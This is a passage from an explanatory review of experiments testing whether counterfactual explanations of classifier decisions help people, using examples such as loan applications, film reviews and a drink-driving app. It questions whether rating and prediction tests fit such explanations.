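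Most of these results are consistent with counterfactual explanations having a small benefit over no explanation. These include the significant gain with the drink-driving app, the nearly significant result for single counterfactuals with house prices, and the inconclusive results of Hase and Bansal. There is much less evidence that counterfactual explanations help more than other kinds. When the psychologists' counterfactual and causal explanations contained the same information, people's predictions were almost equally accurate.

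### Do the tests suit the explanations?

Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did", and compared the ratings with the accuracy of participants' predictions in the edit test. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 on the seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points, so the ratings may have had no connection with accuracy. This is a reason for caution about Cai and colleagues' experiment, which relied on ratings.

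Prediction tests have a different problem. A counterfactual explanation describes one decision, while most tests require people to predict decisions about new cases. Our loan applicant, who owes £15,000, learns that an income of £50,000 would have been enough. She can't be sure from this how the classifier would decide about someone who owes £5,000. Participants in an experiment could in principle work out the rule from the many explanations they see, but they have to remember and combine them. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants said they found it hard to remember what they had learned from just 16 examples.

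It might be fairer to test whether people can predict how a different change to the same case would affect the decision. The edit test does this, but Hase and Bansal generated the edits separately from the explanations, so people could read an explanation about one set of words and then be asked about another. A better question for the loan applicant would be whether the bank would approve her at £48,000 or £55,000. Her answer would show whether she had understood the explanation, but not whether she understood the bank's rule.

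Many of these experiments also could not test the benefit that Miller expected from addressing a person's own foil. If the only possible answers are "over the limit" and "under the limit", everyone has the same foil, so naming it in an explanation adds nothing. In the exercise experiment, which offered seven choices, addressing predicted foils did improve learning.
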